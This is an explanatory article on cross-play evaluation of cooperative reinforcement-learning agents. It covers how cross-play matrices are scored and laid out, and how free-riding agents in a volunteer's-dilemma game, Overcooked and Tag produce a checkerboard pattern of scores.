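# Cross-play evaluation with held-out partners, and the checkerboard pattern left by free-riding agents

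## What cross-play measures and how it is scored

Cross-play evaluation tests artificial agents that have learned to cooperate. The tester pairs agents from separate training runs and compares their scores with those they get with the partners they trained with. An agent that does close to the best possible with its training partner may get almost nothing done with a new one, which is a problem if it is meant to work with another firm's software or with people.

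The agents play a cooperative game, in which they act in the same environment and all receive the same reward. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version. At each step, each agent sees only part of the environment's state, all of them act, and a shared reward function R turns the state and the actions into one number. An agent's policy is the rule it acts by, in practice a neural network, which takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. In a two-player game, the two policies form a joint policy π = (π¹, π²), where the superscript marks the seat (for example, who moves first). J(π¹, π²) is the pair's expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less.

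Some games add a private cost, which penalizes each agent for its own effort. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the utility of agent i as R(a₁, …, a_N) − c_i(a_i) in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. The reward R depends on every agent's actions, while the cost c_i depends only on agent i's own. In one of their examples, two robots push an object to a target. Both receive the reward when it arrives, but each is penalized only for its own effort. An agent in such a game has a reason to free-ride, which means contributing much less than its partner and still sharing the reward.

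A training run starts from networks with random weights and adjusts those weights as the agents play for a very large number of steps. The seed is the number from which the computer generates the randomness in a run, including the initial weights and the exploratory moves. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end in quite different behaviour. In independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard method, each agent plays batches of games, estimates which of its actions turned out better than expected, and shifts its own policy towards them in small, capped steps. Each agent treats its partner as part of the environment, so it adapts to that particular partner's behaviour.

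The self-play score of a pair is J for two policies that trained together (some papers call it training performance). It can be perfect even when each policy depends completely on its training partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine, depending on the seed, and scores the maximum of 1.0 in every game. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, players from two different runs match one time in nine, and their expected score is 0.11.

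Every one of those runs has a perfect self-play score. The agreement on a lever is a convention, an arbitrary choice that helps only if both partners make it, and the self-play score cannot distinguish it from a choice that a stranger could have worked out alone. A stranger could work out the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one of its kind, but no method that maximises self-play will ever pick it. A partner can also be indispensable for simpler reasons, such as doing all the work.

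### The score of a pair and the matrix

Suppose run 1 has produced the joint policy π₁ and run 2 the joint policy π₂. Each contains one policy for each seat, so there are two ways to mix them, and the cross-play score is the average of both:

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁ in seat 1, π₂ in seat 2) + J(π₂ in seat 1, π₁ in seat 2) ]

Scores are averaged over seats because the seats differ in most games. A policy that copes with an unfamiliar partner when it moves first may fail when it moves second.

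With S runs, the tester fills an S × S table called the cross-play matrix. Wolski and colleagues define cell (i, j) as J for the seat-1 policy of run i playing with the seat-2 policy of run j. The S diagonal cells hold the scores of pairs that trained together, and their mean is the average self-play score. The mean of the other S(S − 1) cells is the average cross-play score. The difference between the two means is the self-play–cross-play gap. Here is an invented example with three runs.

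| | Run A, seat 2 | Run B, seat 2 | Run C, seat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, seat 1 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Run B, seat 1 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Run C, seat 1 | 14 | 6 | 22 |

The diagonal mean is (20 + 18 + 22) / 3 = 20. The cross-play score is ½(4 + 8) = 6 for runs A and B, ½(12 + 14) = 13 for A and C, and ½(4 + 6) = 5 for B and C. These scores average to 8, which is necessarily also the mean of the six off-diagonal cells, 48 / 6. The gap is 20 − 8 = 12.

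The mean of 8 describes none of the three pairings well. A and C play tolerably well together, but B plays poorly with both, which can't be seen from its self-play score of 18. Hu and colleagues therefore also report cross-play with the worst model removed. In the example, removing B raises cross-play from 8 to 13. There is no rule for which figure to use. B belongs in the average when estimating how a random pair from this method will do. One odd run out of three is weak evidence either way about whether the method usually finds compatible behaviour.

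A gap of 12 points is also proportionally larger in a game worth 25 points than in one worth 500. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) divides the gap by the diagonal mean, which here gives 12 / 20 = 0.6, a loss of 60 per cent. This ratio is useful when scores are well above zero, but private costs can push a score to zero or below, which makes the ratio meaningless.

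A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show that agents play well, because agents that have learned nothing score as badly with strangers as with each other. In the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, one version of a method that Hu and colleagues tried and dropped averaged 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. Wolski and colleagues guard against this by discarding any implementation whose self-play score falls below a threshold before they look at cross-play.

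Each cell is an average over many games, because cards and starting positions vary. Hu and colleagues played 10,000 games per cell, while Qu and colleagues, whose matrices had many more cells, mostly played 100 or fewer.

### Two layouts

The example above gives each run one row, for its seat-1 policy, and one column, for its seat-2 policy. In this run-by-run layout, the diagonal contains exactly the pairs that trained together. Lanctot and colleagues use the same layout for their "joint-policy correlation" matrix.

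In the agent-by-agent layout every agent has both a row and a column, whichever seat it trained in. Take two runs, A and B, each of which trained two separate networks:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | copy | trained | cross | cross |
| A2 | trained | copy | cross | cross |
| B1 | cross | cross | copy | trained |
| B2 | cross | cross | trained | copy |

The main diagonal now pairs each policy with a copy of itself, a pair that never trained together. The self-play scores are next to the diagonal, inside 2 × 2 blocks. Averaging everything off the diagonal, as in the earlier recipe, would therefore mix four trained pairs with eight cross-play pairs. If trained pairs score 20 and cross-play pairs score 8, the result is (4 × 20 + 8 × 8) / 12 = 12, which is 50% higher than the actual cross-play score.

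The two layouts match when a single network plays both seats during training, which is how Hu and colleagues describe self-play, because a copy of the network is then the partner it trained with. The layouts differ when two networks learn side by side, which is also when one can become the worker and the other the free-rider.

The layout of a published figure is not always clear. Qu and colleagues compare IPPO with SRPO, their variant of it, which trains each agent against an adversary that stays close to its partner's behaviour. They ran each method 30 times and published a 60 × 60 matrix of 30 IPPO and 30 SRPO agents. The matrix has one row per run, which fits the run-by-run layout. But they also describe a population of agents in "all pairwise combinations", which sounds like the agent-by-agent layout, and they say that training performance appears in the "diagonal blocks", which could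 fit either.

When two players share a single reward, they have the same score, and that score goes into the cell. If each player is also penalized for its own effort, their scores can differ, so the experimenter has to choose one or combine them. Qu and colleagues report the pair's average, which can be the same whether one agent does all the work or each does half.

### Who counts as a held-out partner

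A held-out partner is one that the evaluated agent never met in training. That leaves a lot of room, and papers that report "unseen partners" can mean any of the following:

- An agent from another seed. The code and the settings are the same, and only the random numbers differ. This is the cheapest option and the usual one.
- An agent from another implementation of the same algorithm. Two teams that work from one published description will make different choices about network layers or learning-rate schedules. Wolski and colleagues imitate this by varying such details themselves.
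- An agent from another algorithm, trained towards a different objective.
- A purpose-built test agent, often a set of hand-written rules. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) put eleven agents through games with each of seven such partners, most of them rule-based and one of which simply made random legal moves, and drew the seat of the tested agent at random.
- A person. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi without being experts, and had each of them play with two bots.

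The list is ordered roughly from the partners most similar to the agent to the least similar, but nobody has shown that difficulty rises in the same order. A clumsy rule-based agent might be easier to work with than a highly skilled one trained from a different seed.

### Where the test comes from

The problem predates the term "cross-play". *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged the field to build an agent that could collaborate with "previously unknown teammates", such as rescue robots that different developers send to the same earthquake. It called the problem ad hoc teamwork and proposed a way to compare two agents. The tester draws a task and a team from a pool of potential teammates, removes one team member at random, and records the team's score with each agent in the empty place. The tester repeats this many times and adds up each agent's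 scores. Every team drawn must be able to do the tasks to a minimum standard, and every agent in the pool must belong to at least one team that can do so, because otherwise a bad result might be the teammates' fault.

This procedure grades one agent against a pool of partners, while a cross-play matrix usually grades a training method by testing whether the agents it produces can work with each other. Researchers on ad hoc teamwork also typically let the agent study its teammates and adapt during play. In zero-shot coordination, the setting of Hu and colleagues, the policy is fixed before the first game. Zero-shot coordination is easier in one respect, because the partners are also trained to play with strangers.

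Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed testing agents with teammates from a held-out pool, in random seats, over at least 1,000 trials per team. Beforehand, the agent could study ten games that its future teammates had played among themselves. They also recommended a crosstable of the pool's members playing one another, to check that the pool was diverse. According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), learning agents that they had trained independently scored 20 to 22 points in self-play but 0 to 5 when paired with one another.

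Hu and colleagues introduced the term "cross-play" in 2020 for pairing different models trained by the same method. They called it a "cheap proxy" for play with people, because if runs that differ only in seed or network architecture cannot coordinate, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from some other process, let alone with humans. This is a good argument for rejecting a method that fails cross-play, but not for accepting one that passes. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) found that five separately trained copies of Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent, played about as well with each other as with themselves. One of them even did better with any of the other four than with its own copy. Testing only across seeds would have missed Rainbow's weakness with other kinds of partner. With seven rule-based agents, the best of the five averaged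 4.67 points, while the rule-based agents scored 10.39 among themselves.

### Held-out partners and held-out levels

Cross-play is easy to confuse with the more familiar practice of testing an agent on held-out levels, where a level is one layout of the environment, such as a kitchen or maze. That test changes the layout and keeps the partner the same, so it can expose an agent that has memorised a map but not one that has memorised a partner.

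In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) ran both tests and then combined them. They trained agents on sets of 1 to 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 new ones. The difference between scores on training levels and new levels, the "generalisation gap", fell to nearly zero at around 1,000 training levels in all four games. They then had agents from differently trained populations play together, on new levels and on a level that every population had trained on.

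One of the games was Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On the familiar level, two agents trained only on that level worked together fairly well, and pairs trained on 100 or 1,000 levels did best. Scores generally dropped when an agent trained on one level was paired with an agent trained on many. Both agents had trained on the familiar level, and each kind could do the task with a partner of its own kind, so the drop suggests a mismatch between the partners. Testing the agents on new levels with their old partners would not have revealed this mismatch.

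Qu and colleagues separate the two changes in Tag, a game in which two chasers try to catch a runner. They train the runner first and then hold it fixed, so it is effectively part of the chasers' environment. At test time they can replace a chaser's teammate, the runner, or both. A loss is a cross-play loss if only the teammate is new, but it is closer to failing on a new level if only the runner is new, even though the runner is also an agent.

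## A two-action game that produces the checkerboard

A game with two players and two actions, which Qu and colleagues use as an example, is enough to reproduce free-riding, and its whole cross-play matrix can be filled in by hand. Each player either collaborates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The shared reward is 1 if at least one of them collaborates and 0 if both defect. Each player who collaborates loses 0.4. If one player collaborates, the other would lose 0.4 by collaborating too, without raising the shared reward.

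In the table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

| | Partner collaborates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You collaborate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1.0 |
| You defect | 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

If your partner collaborates, you do better by defecting (1.0 against 0.6). If your partner defects, you do better by collaborating (0.6 against 0). So the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither player can gain by changing its action alone. In each, one player collaborates and the other free-rides.

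The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Suppose your partner collaborates with probability p. Defecting then earns you p on average, while collaborating earns 0.6 whatever your partner does. These payoffs are equal when p is 0.6, so if both players collaborate 60% of the time, neither has a reason to change. Both defect in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games. Each player's average payoff is 0.84 in reward minus 0.24 in costs, which is 0.6.

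The game is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of situations where one volunteer can provide something for everybody and each person would rather someone else did it. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) gives a two-player version about animals that notice a predator. An animal that raises the alarm loses c, and if neither raises it, both suffer damage a. In the symmetric equilibrium, each animal keeps quiet with probability c/a. Setting c to 0.4 and a to 1 gives the game above.

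Archetti adds that the unequal equilibria work only if the players decide in advance who will volunteer. Two agents that train together can settle this over thousands of games, but agents from different runs have not played together before.

The unequal equilibria also give the pair its highest possible mean payoff, which is 0.8 when one player works, compared with 0.6 when both do and 0 when neither does. A tester who looks only at self-play scores would therefore see nothing wrong with a pair in which one player free-rides.

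### Three trained pairs

Suppose that three training runs each end with one worker (W), which always collaborates, and one free-rider (F), which always defects. The scores in this example, and the figures derived from them below, are calculated from the payoff table, not measured from trained agents. Each cell shows the mean payoff of the two players, and pairs that trained together are in bold.

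| | W1 | F1 | W2 | F2 | W3 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F1 | **0.8** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| W2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.8** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| W3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.8** |
| F3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.8** | 0 |

High and low cells alternate along every free-rider's row, forming the checkerboard pattern. Qu and colleagues report this pattern in agents trained on Overcooked and Tag, and attribute it to free-riders being paired with each other.

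The self-play score is 0.8. The cross-play score is the mean of the 24 cells that remain after excluding the six on the main diagonal and the six in bold. These 24 cells contain equal numbers of four pairings: worker with worker (0.6), worker with free-rider (0.8), free-rider with worker (0.8) and free-rider with free-rider (0). Their mean is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 0.25.

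This loss falls entirely on the free-riders. A free-rider earns 1.0 with its own partner. With agents from other runs, it earns 1.0 half of the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. A worker earns 0.6 with anyone, because its payoff doesn't depend on its partner. The three free-riders therefore rank first among the six agents by training payoff, but last by average payoff with agents from other runs. The matrix of mean payoffs can't show this reversal.

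If three runs all end at the symmetric equilibrium instead, every cell of their matrix is 0.6, so there is no gap between self-play and cross-play. Their self-play score is lower than that of the free-riding pairs (0.6 against 0.8), but their cross-play score is slightly higher (0.6 against 0.55). They also leave the task undone less often in cross-play (16% of games against 25%).

Agents trained by reinforcement learning rarely act with complete certainty, because the usual methods give them a small reward for randomness to keep them exploring. Qu and colleagues include such an entropy bonus in their analysis of the game, with a weight of 0.2, and still find one symmetric equilibrium and two with free-riding. Solving for the unequal ones gives a worker that collaborates about 88% of the time and a free-rider that does so about 20%. Excluding the bonus from the scores, a worker and a free-rider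 average 0.69, two workers 0.63 and two free-riders 0.27. The pattern is the same but fainter, and the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.12.

The problem gets somewhat worse in larger teams. Suppose a team of N needs one worker, each run produces one worker and N − 1 free-riders, and the tester builds a new team by picking one agent at random from each of N runs. The chance that nobody in the new team works is ((N − 1)/N)^N, which is 25% for two agents, 30% for three and 32% for four. Archetti finds a similar effect in the symmetric equilibrium. If raising the alarm lowers an animal's payoff by 0.3 and having no alarm lowers every animal's payoff by 1, nobody raises the alarm in 9% of cases with two animals and 26% with ten.

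### What the picture depends on

In the matrix above, two workers do a little worse than a worker and a free-rider because both spend effort on the same job, but the job gets done. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, their cells would look only slightly darker than the best ones. The pairs of free-riders, which make up a quarter of the cells, stand out.

In a full checkerboard, half of the cells are dark, so workers must also fail with each other. This can happen when two cooks head for the same onion and block each other's path. Suppose such collisions lower each worker's score by another 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1. Average cross-play then drops from 0.55 to 0.425. A worker now does depend on its partner, because it has learned to work in a kitchen where the other cook stands still. A full checkerboard therefore points to both a lack of effort when two free-riders are paired and collisions when two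 workers are paired.

The pattern also depends on the order of the agents. Listing them as W1, W2, W3, F1, F2, F3 groups the same scores into four solid 3 × 3 blocks: 0.6 at the top left, 0 at the bottom right and 0.8 in the other two. This order is easier to read, but you need to know the roles to produce it. If the agents are listed by seat and the free-rider is in seat 1 in some runs and seat 2 in others, the dark cells form irregular patches that are easy to mistake for noise.

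The run-by-run layout can hide the failure completely, because each axis has only one seat. If the worker is in seat 1 in every run, every row is a worker and every column is a free-rider, so all the cells are 0.8 and the gap is zero. Averaging over seats, as the usual cross-play score does, doesn't change this, because two seat-2 policies still never play each other.

If the roles are reversed in run 2, the failure becomes visible:

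| | Run 1, seat 2 (F1) | Run 2, seat 2 (W2) | Run 3, seat 2 (F3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, seat 1 (W1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Run 2, seat 1 (F2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Run 3, seat 1 (W3) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The off-diagonal mean is now 2.8 / 6 = 0.47. If there are many runs and a fraction q of them have their free-rider in seat 1, the expected gap in this layout is q(1 − q). The gap is largest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5, and it is zero when q is 0 or 1.

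If the same seat free-rides in every run, the agent-by-agent layout shows perfectly regular checks, while the run-by-run layout of the same agents shows none. This is most likely to happen in games where the seats differ. Archetti notes that when one player loses less by volunteering than the others do, that player will be the first to volunteer, and a cook who starts next to the onions is in that position. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the agents will be used. A free-rider that will always sit in seat 2, opposite a worker from some run of the same method, will do fine. If it might face another free-rider, the tester has to pair two seat-2 policies, which requires a game where either policy can play from either seat.

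### Why training does not correct it

The free-rider has no incentive to change. Its partner always works, so the free-rider earns 1.0 by idling and would earn 0.6 by working. The partner has no incentive to change either, because it would earn 0 if it stopped working. Playing against another free-rider would teach the free-rider to work, but this never happens during training.

Suppose a share k of an agent's training games were against idle partners. Idling would earn 1 − k on average and working would still earn 0.6, so working would earn more once k exceeded 0.4. In a fixed pair with a reliable worker, k is 0. In cross-play against agents from other runs, k is 0.5, which would be enough to favor working, but the agent is no longer learning by then. SRPO in effect raises k during training, because its adversary may stop working.

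Two agents that start out almost identical can end up in opposite roles because the symmetric equilibrium is unstable. Suppose that early in training agent 1 happens to collaborate 65% of the time and agent 2 55% of the time. Defecting earns agent 2 an average of 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 from collaborating, so agent 2 shifts towards defecting. Defecting would earn agent 1 only 0.55, so agent 1 shifts towards collaborating. Each agent's shift increases the other's incentive to keep shifting, so the small initial difference grows until one agent does all the work.

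*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested this kind of divergence on people using Hawk-Dove, a game with the same structure in which the Hawk is the free-rider. Theory predicts that if everyone plays with everyone, the group will settle at the mixed equilibrium. If players are split into two groups and only play against members of the other group, the mixed equilibrium becomes unstable, and one group should end up all Hawks and the other all Doves. This holds for any learning process in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common.

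The experiment had eight sessions, most with twelve students. The students played twenty two-minute periods and could switch between the two actions at any time. A Hawk facing a Dove earned 15 and the Dove earned 3. Halfway through, the experimenters switched from one form of matching to the other without telling the students. Behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium when everyone played with everyone, but moved clearly towards the unequal outcome when each half played only with the other half, even though that outcome gives one group a fifth of what the other earns.

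Two networks that train as a fixed pair are like the separate groups, because each only plays with the other. The comparison is loose, since each "group" is a single network, but it suggests that the training arrangement matters as much as the payoffs. By the same reasoning, one network that plays both seats and cannot tell them apart should drift towards the 60% mixture.

An agent can also play mostly with its own partner and sometimes with others. Martínez Martínez, in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, analysed Hawk-Dove with a parameter that sets how often players meet their own group, and found a third outcome that neither extreme produces. With the payoffs used here, it appears when agents meet their own kind in 40% to 50% of games. The workers still work every time, and the free-riders sometimes work too. An occasional game against another run's free-rider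 would therefore not change the outcome.

Training doesn't always settle into roles, though. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes a grid game in which two agents each walk to a shared cooperation zone or to their own defection zone. Each gets 2 per step if both cooperate. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.5. If both defect, they get nothing. According to the paper, the two mirror-image equilibria make ordinary learning "extremely unstable". A run that never settles would probably also score poorly in self-play, so a tester who checks that score first has a good chance of catching it.

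Free-riding doesn't require a private cost either. Without one, the idle agent would still earn 1 whether it worked or not, so it would have no incentive to start. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes it to agents' difficulty in working out their own contributions to a shared reward. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can also arise after one agent has learned something useful, when the other may be discouraged from exploring because its early attempts would disrupt what already works.

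### Testing for free-riding

Low cross-play scores can have causes other than free-riding, and dark cells alone don't identify the cause. The two-action game suggests a test, which is to measure each agent's effort, assign roles from it, and check whether the roles predict which cells are dark.

If the game has private costs, they measure effort. Qu and colleagues define the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the two players' expected costs at equilibrium. In the two-action game, δ is 0 at the symmetric equilibrium and 0.4 for a worker and a free-rider, or about 0.28 with the entropy bonus. The tester should measure effort only in the trained pairs and label the agents before looking at cross-play. Otherwise the tester may call an agent a free-rider because it did badly with partners it didn't train with, which makes the test circular.

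The most informative cells pair a worker from one run with a free-rider from another. If free-riding is the whole explanation, these pairs should score as well as pairs that trained together, since any reliable worker can replace another. Pairs of free-riders should score close to zero, and a log of their games should show both agents idle. If both are working and still score close to zero, something other than free-riding is causing the low score.

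The lever game, in which two players score only if they pick the same lever, gives a different result. Players from different runs usually fail, even though both make the same effort, so δ is 0 and there are no roles to assign. Real agents may both free-ride and fail to coordinate. If pairs trained together score 0.8, workers score 0.5 with free-riders from other runs, and two free-riders score 0, then free-riding explains the zero but not the drop from 0.8 to 0.5.

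This needs more than a few runs to be convincing. All the cells in a row share an agent, so they are not independent. One remedy is to randomly swap the two labels within each run, repeatedly, and check how often the shuffled labels predict the scores as well as the real ones do. With three runs there are only eight ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect fit would come up by chance one time in eight. With 30 runs there are more than a billion possible assignments.

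Private costs are an imperfect measure of effort, because an agent that wanders about incurs them without contributing, while one that waits in the right place may contribute a lot. Many games don't have private costs. In those games, the tester can replace one agent with a dummy that does nothing. In the two-action game, replacing the worker lowers the shared reward from 1 to 0, and replacing the free-rider changes nothing. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, instead estimate whether an agent's observations have a causal link to the team's reward, and use this to detect and penalise lazy agents during training. For language models that work together in conversation, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) lists methods that estimate how much one agent's message influences later decisions,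 for example by resampling or by suppressing the next model's attention to it.

Average effort can also miss a division of labour. Archetti points out that players can share the cost by taking turns, as Florida scrub jays do when they keep watch for predators. Two agents that alternate perfectly make equal efforts, so δ is 0, and their mean payoff is still 0.8. Now pair two such agents from different runs. If they work on opposite turns, their mean payoff is again 0.8. If they work on the same turns, both work half of the time and neither works the other half, so their mean payoff is 0.3. The matrix would have the same kind of light and dark cells, although neither agent is a free-rider and they differ only in their convention for when to work.

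## Overcooked and Tag: where the pattern was reported

Qu and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology named the checkerboard pattern in a February 2026 preprint. They trained pairs of agents with IPPO on Tag and a simplified version of Overcooked, and found alternating good and bad cells when they mixed the pairs. They took this as evidence that IPPO agents learn to free-ride.

| | Overcooked gridworld | Tag |
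|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 for picking up an onion, 10 for delivering it | 1 for touching the runner |
| Private costs | 0.2 per move, 2 per collision | none |
| Runs per method | 30 | 30 |
| Training steps per run | about 2 million | about 30 million |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| What changes at test time | the partner | the partner, the runner or both |

### The Overcooked gridworld

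This version of Overcooked leaves out most of the cooking. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with two onion sources and a pot in the middle. An agent picks up an onion by stepping onto it, can carry only one at a time, and delivers it by walking into the pot. An empty source produces a new onion with a probability of 0.2 per step. Both agents see the whole grid, including each other's position and whether the other is carrying an onion.

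Only moves and collisions have private costs, so standing still is free.

According to Qu and colleagues, IPPO "always" ended with one agent that avoided moving and collected the reward from its partner's deliveries. If that is true of all 30 runs, IPPO very likely produces such an agent more than 90% of the time in this setup.

The matrix of 30 IPPO and 30 SRPO agents has four quarters of 30 × 30 cells. The checkerboard appears in the top left quarter, where IPPO agents are paired with each other. The bottom right quarter pairs SRPO agents with each other, and the other two quarters pair IPPO agents with SRPO agents.

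IPPO's average score drops drastically from training pairs to cross-play pairs, and the standard deviation grows. SRPO's scores hardly change. IPPO's larger spread is weak evidence of free-riding by itself. Free-riding would produce it, because some cross-play pairs contain a worker and others don't, but so would incompatible habits if a few runs happened to match.

The matrix caption lists 10 episodes of 128 steps per cell, but the paper's appendix lists 100 episodes of 100 steps. The sampling error in each cell would be about three times as large with 10 episodes as with 100. That could make the pattern less clear but is unlikely to create one.

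The matrix probably uses the run-by-run layout, because it has one row per run and the paper places Tag's training performance "on the diagonal". The agents' starting positions are symmetric, so the free-rider should end up in each seat about half the time, which is enough for this layout to show the failures.

A full checkerboard would also require pairs of workers to fail, but Qu and colleagues attribute the pattern to pairs of free-riders and don't discuss clashes between workers.

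In this game, a reader could tell the two failures apart by their scores. Two agents that stand still score 0, while two that keep trying to walk through each other each lose 2.2 per step, or about 280 over 128 steps. Agents that act somewhat randomly would get past each other before then, but two clashing workers can still score much lower than two free-riders. A cell well below zero therefore suggests wasted or obstructive effort.

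### Why a cook would stand still

Qu and colleagues describe the gridworld as a social dilemma, because moves are penalised and each agent would prefer its partner to make them. But the penalty is small compared with the reward. Each agent gets 11 points for every onion delivered. If the pot is in the exact centre, fetching and delivering an onion takes at most seven moves, even from a corner, for a total penalty of 1.4 points.

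A second cook that moved at all 128 steps would incur 25.6 in movement penalties. It would still make a net gain by adding just three onions to the pair's total, as long as it avoided collisions. One cook should usually leave onions to spare, because a cook that needs seven moves per onion can deliver 18 in an episode, while the two sources can produce about 50. One cook could nearly keep up with the supply only if the onions were right next to the pot.

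The gridworld therefore differs from the two-action game, in which a second worker adds nothing to the shared reward. An idle cook here is probably missing out on points. It can still get stuck standing idle because IPPO changes a policy in small steps. When an idle agent starts moving a little more, it loses reward for each move, sometimes bumps into its partner, and at first rarely gets an onion all the way to the pot. Its score falls, so training pushes it back towards standing still, even though learning the whole job would raise its score.

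SRPO pairs, in which both agents contribute, scored higher in training than IPPO pairs, which also suggests that the second cook could have helped. The idle cook is still a free-rider in that it does much less than its partner and shares the reward. But the private costs may matter more as an obstacle to learning than as a reason to shirk.

### Tag, with a new partner or a new runner

Tag comes from PettingZoo, a public collection of multi-agent test environments. Two chasers pursue a runner around two fixed obstacles for up to 100 steps. Qu and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed while the chasers learned, so that the chasers' task was purely cooperative.

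The Tag evaluation produced two 60 × 60 matrices, one with the runner the chasers had trained against and one with an unfamiliar runner. Each cell is an average over 100 episodes of 100 steps.

With the familiar runner, IPPO chasers did well with their training partners, slightly better than SRPO chasers did with theirs. When Qu and colleagues swapped the partners, IPPO's average score dropped sharply, its standard deviation grew, and the checkerboard pattern reappeared, while SRPO's scores hardly changed. With the unfamiliar runner, IPPO's performance fell drastically.

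Only the first of these losses is clearly due to partners. Comparing the two matrices' scores for pairs that trained together would measure the effect of the runner alone. The two weaknesses may be connected, because a pair that relies on one chaser has no backup when that chaser can't catch a new runner. But the loss against a new runner would also occur if both chasers had learned the old runner's habits.

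The paper's claims about free-riding are weaker for Tag than for Overcooked. IPPO "always" free-rides in Overcooked, but in Tag its policies "often encode free-riding" and can also overfit to conventions the two chasers developed in training. Either problem could lower cross-play scores.

The definition of free-riding also doesn't fit Tag, because the degree of free-riding, δ, is a difference in private costs and Tag has none. Qu and colleagues took the rewards from the standard game and multiplied them by 0.1, without adding a penalty for movement. So δ is 0 for every pair in Tag, even if one chaser never moves. Their proof that strategic risk aversion reduces free-riding works by limiting δ, so it doesn't apply to Tag either.

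In Tag, the entropy bonus is the closest thing to a private incentive not to help, because it rewards each agent for acting less predictably. A chaser whose partner can do the job alone might gain a little more from wandering than from helping. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bonus's weight is small, and Qu and colleagues found that no weight they tried gave IPPO reliable cross-play in either game.

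### Lazy agents without private costs

Idle agents had appeared years earlier in games where agents had only a shared reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) named the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*. They trained pairs of agents on seven tasks in small mazes and gave each pair a single team reward.

One method used a single learner that received both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions. This arrangement had no conflict of interest, because the same learner controlled the whole team and was trained to maximize the team's reward. Yet on several tasks it learned an inefficient policy in which only one agent was active.

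Sunehag and colleagues explain this by saying that the second agent's exploration interfered with what the first had already learned, so training discouraged the second agent from exploring. The same may well happen in the gridworld, where clumsy exploration reduces reward even more because each move and collision incurs a penalty.

Agents that learn separately also face a credit-assignment problem: they must work out how much each of them contributed to a shared reward. Suppose the number of times chaser A touches the runner varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, and chaser B could add an average of 0.1 touches per episode by joining in. To compare joining in with wandering about, B would need 800 episodes of each before the standard error of the difference fell to 0.1, which is as large as the effect.

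The chasers in Tag train for at least 300,000 episodes, so B could detect such an effect if it had only one choice to evaluate. But B has to evaluate a choice at every step while A's behaviour keeps changing. Until B's help has a noticeable effect, the reward does little to favour one action over another.

More data doesn't always solve this. *COSAC* (2026) studies teams that act in a fixed order, including chains of language models, and calls credit assignment from a single team reward "underdetermined". If two agents always act in the same way and their team always scores 1, the scores are equally consistent with either agent having earned all the reward. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. *COSAC* estimates this from a batch of the team's own attempts and credits each agent for its direct contribution and its effect on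 the agents after it.

Sunehag and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how little each agent could see. In their mazes, an agent saw two squares to either side and four ahead, so it often received rewards for things its teammate did out of sight. It could easily connect those rewards with whatever it was doing at the time. This is a poor explanation for the gridworld, where both agents see everything.

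Their remedy was to estimate the team's future reward as a sum of terms, one for each agent:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q̃₁(h¹, a₁) + Q̃₂(h², a₂)

Here hⁱ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training adjusts the sum to fit the team's reward, and each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own term. Designs that used this decomposition clearly outperformed both the single learner and fully independent agents. The comparison used the agents' scores from the last part of training, so it doesn't show how lazy agents would have done with partners from other runs.

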